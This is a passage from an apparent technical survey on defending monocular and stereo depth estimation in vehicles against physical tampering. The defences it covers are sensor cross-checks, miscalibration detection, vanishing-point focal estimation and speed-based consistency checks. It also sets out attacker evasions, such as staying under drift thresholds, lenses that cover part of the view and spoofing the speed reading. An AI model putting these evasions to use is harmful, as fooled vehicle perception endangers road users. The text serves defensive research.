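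To defeat the comparison, an attacker would have to make different kinds of sensors report the same false distance, which takes far more than a lens on a camera, or keep the difference between their readings within the tolerance, which limits the harm.

A second camera helps only if the system checks for disagreement. When He, Zhuang and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as 2 metres away, even though the other side was clean. They suggest inspecting the optics and comparing the camera with other sensors as defences, but have not tested this.

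### Detecting a changed focal length or distortion

Many depth models avoid the ambiguity by using the camera's focal length. He, Wang and Hu feed it to the network, and so does *FS-Depth* (2023), a model for indoor scenes. *Metric3D* (2023) converts training images to a standard camera. These methods help when the focal length is known, but an added lens makes the stored value wrong. If the system knew that the effective focal length had risen from 1,000 to 1,250 pixels, it could correct the estimate:

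$$16 \text{ metres} \times \frac{1{,}250}{1{,}000} = 20 \text{ metres}.$$

A defence must therefore detect that the focal length has changed. In *Learning Camera Miscalibration Detection*, Cramariuc, Petrov and colleagues (2020) trained a network to do this from a single image. Software normally corrects a photo's distortion with stored camera settings before using it. The researchers corrected photos with deliberately wrong settings, changing the focal length by between −5% and +20% and the distortion by up to 15% either way. The network learned to estimate how far, on average, the errors had moved the pixels.

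The network worked on new scenes, and a version trained in Boston was about as accurate in Singapore. But each camera model may need its own network, and the researchers did not test the method with a real change of lens or against an attacker. In their simulations, the network's measure also tracked physical changes to the camera less closely than changes to the stored settings. A 1.25-times lens over the whole view is slightly outside the training range, and a lens over part of the view is a different problem.

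Lens distortion provides another clue, because it bends straight lines. *Autocamera Calibration for traffic surveillance cameras with wide angle lenses* (2020) tries different focal lengths until the curved paths of moving objects become straight. An added lens could change this bending, so an attacker who knew that the defender was checking for it would need a lens that enlarges the image without noticeably distorting it.

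Any alarm for changes in focal length has to tolerate normal drift. In *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020), four calibrations over about 12 kilometres of ordinary driving gave focal lengths that varied by 6.6%. An alarm set just above that level would catch a magnification of 1.25 but miss one of 1.06. Even an attacker who knew about the alarm and stayed below its threshold could make a car at 20 metres appear no closer than about 18.8 metres.

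### Estimating the focal length from the image

A depth system can also estimate the focal length from the scene instead of relying on a stored value. Parallel lines, such as the edges of a building, seem to meet at a vanishing point in the image. If $p$ and $q$ are the vanishing points of two perpendicular directions and $c$ is the image centre, then

$$f^2 = -(p-c)\cdot(q-c).$$

For example, vanishing points 800 pixels to the left of the centre and 1,250 pixels to the right give a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A lens that magnifies the image by 1.25 moves them to 1,000 and 1,562.5 pixels from the centre, which raises the estimated focal length to 1,250 pixels, so the estimate includes the lens's effect.

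*A Reliable Online Method for Joint Estimation of Focal Length and Camera Rotation* (2022) estimates both by sorting line segments in the image into three perpendicular directions, which works better with buildings than on open roads. Even in a city, the formula fails when the camera points straight down a street, because one vanishing point is at the centre of the image and the other is infinitely far away. An attacker would have to rely on such scenes, or cover only part of the view with the lens so that no single focal length fits the image.

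Video helps mainly when the car turns. *Practical Auto-Calibration for Spatial Scene-Understanding from Crowdsourced Dashcamera Videos* (2020) recovers the focal length only from turns, because driving straight does not provide enough information. A lens fitted to the camera while the car is parked could therefore go unnoticed until the car first turns.

Knowing the car's speed would remove much of this problem. If a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a parked vehicle 20 metres away, the vehicle grows by 5.3% in the image over the next tenth of a second. A fixed lens enlarges both frames equally, so the growth is still 5.3%. A vehicle that was really 16 metres away would grow by 6.7%, so the mismatch would expose a false estimate of 16 metres. This check works only for objects that are stationary or whose speed is known. To get around it, an attacker would have to change the magnification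 during the approach or tamper with the speed reading as well.
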